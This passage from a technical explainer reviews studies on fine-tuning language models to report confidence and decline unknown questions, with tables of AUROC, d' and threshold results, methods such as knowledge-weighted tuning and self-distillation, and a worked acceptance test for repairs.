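Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested how well trained confidence carries over to new subjects and to a different way of reporting it. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the model gave its most common answer. Some copies of GPT-4.1-mini learned to state a confidence equal to the actual accuracy of answers with that level of agreement. Others learned to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and others learned both tasks. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence on three subjects that were not in the training data:

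| Test set | Before | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training the model to state its confidence also helped on new subjects, but the average gain was 0.05, compared with 0.17 on the subjects in the training data. Answer accuracy hardly changed. Neither training to state confidence nor training to compare questions improved performance on the other task. If both tasks relied on one internal signal that training had improved, training on either should have helped with the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns them as separate routines.

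Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC on all three sets. In Llama-3.1-70B it also improved stated confidence, but comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone. A better confidence rating doesn't guarantee better decisions to decline, so a company that wants its model to decline questions should train and test declining directly.

After the model was trained to state its confidence, its average gap between confidence and accuracy on TruthfulQA grew from 0.10 to 0.18, but its AUROC also rose. A company that checked only calibration would have rejected the model even though its discrimination had improved.

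### Weighting examples by what the model knows

If the company is willing to repeat the fine-tuning, it can change how strongly each example affects the model. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method called knowledge-weighted tuning. Before training, the model answers each question five times, and the share of right answers is its knowledge score k. The example's weight is then

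w = (5k + 1) / 6

A fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. In training examples for facts it never gets right, a marker meaning "I don't know" follows the correct answer. The trained model therefore always gives an answer and adds the marker when the answer is doubtful.

The study trained Llama 3.2 3B in this way and compared it with *R-Tuning*, adapted to use the same marker. Treating the marker as a decline, the published rates give these values:

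| Question set | R-Tuning: H, F | d' | c | Knowledge-weighted: H, F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 90%, 50% | 1.25 | −0.63 | 56%, 11% | 1.36 | 0.53 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 90%, 75% | 0.58 | −0.97 | 51%, 22% | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| SciQ (science) | 74%, 44% | 0.77 | −0.25 | 22%, 4% | 1.02 | 1.28 |

Knowledge weighting improved discrimination somewhat on all three sets, but most of its large reduction in false alarms came from a higher threshold, which also lowered the hit rate. On SciQ, the model marked only 22% of its wrong answers.

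Accuracy fell slightly compared with ordinary SFT, from 31.0% to 29.8% on HaluEval, from 20.4% to 18.5% on MedQA and from 62.7% to 62.6% on SciQ. The marker caused this drop, since the same weights averaged 37.0% with the marker and 39.2% without it, compared with 38.0% for ordinary SFT.

The method worked less evenly on unfamiliar kinds of questions. On the SelfAware set, the model marked 17% of the questions it answered correctly and 53% (calculated from the published scores) of the answerable ones it got wrong, which gives a d' of 1.03. But it marked only 16% of the unanswerable questions, so its d' for separating these from questions it answered correctly was about zero. The model had learned nothing useful about unanswerable questions from training on gaps in factual knowledge, which a single score for the whole set would not have shown.

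### Protecting facts during fine-tuning

None of these repairs is meant to restore facts that fine-tuning has damaged. Kaplan and colleagues traced that damage to interference from similar new facts and tested two ways to prevent it, one for when the company wants the model to learn the new facts and one for when it doesn't.

If it does, the method is self-distillation. The model first trains for one pass on facts it already knows, to learn the format. A frozen copy of this checkpoint becomes the teacher. The model then trains on all the data with a penalty for departing from the teacher:

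loss = task loss + λ × divergence from the teacher

The divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in the main experiments. Accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell from its peak by about 15 points with ordinary SFT and by about 2 with self-distillation. The self-distilled model learned nearly as many new facts, ending less than 1.5 points behind ordinary SFT.

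Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such methods, and final accuracy on the known facts was between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Their explanation is that interference changes the model's preferences among possible answers, which the teacher's probabilities constrain directly, while a limit on the size of weight changes does not.

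If the company only wants to teach a format or style, it can freeze part of the model. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and froze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B were:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
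| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Both methods also worked on the Alpaca instructions. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge model chose the self-distilled model's replies 52.3% of the time, the ordinary model's 50.5% and the attention-only model's 47.2%.

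Both methods may still leave the threshold where ordinary SFT would put it. The teacher in self-distillation has already trained on questions that all have answers. If it has stopped declining to answer, the penalty will preserve that behavior along with the facts. A company that uses either method should measure d' and c afterwards.

### An acceptance test

A repair should pass a test whose questions and margins the company has fixed beforehand:

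1. Discrimination has risen. The confidence interval for the gain in d' or AUROC lies above zero, on kinds of questions and a form of reply that the repair did not use.
2. Accuracy has held. When the model must answer every question, its accuracy on the company's task and on facts the original model knew stays within the margin.
3. The threshold appears separately. The report gives c, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

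The tester relabels the questions for the repaired checkpoint and compares that checkpoint with a copy repaired on shuffled labels, as in a relearning test.

Suppose the company tries two repairs on model B and tests each on 500 known and 500 unknown questions of a new kind, on which the original and model B have the same rates as before:

| | H | F | F1 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 20% | 0.74 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
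| Model B | 35% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Repair 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.65 | 0.46 | −0.61 |
| Repair 2 | 65% | 21% | 0.70 | 1.19 | 0.21 |

Only repair 2 passes the check on discrimination, although both repairs look successful by F1. Repair 2 raises d' by 0.74 (95% confidence interval about 0.50 to 0.97). Repair 1 just moved the threshold, and the model now declines 65% of the questions it could answer.

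Showing that repair 2 has restored the original model's discrimination requires a stricter test. Its d' is 0.17 lower than the original model's, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.37. Repair 2 fails the equivalence test because the interval extends past the 0.3 margin that the company chose earlier. The company can report a large improvement, but it would need more questions or a better repair to claim a full recovery.
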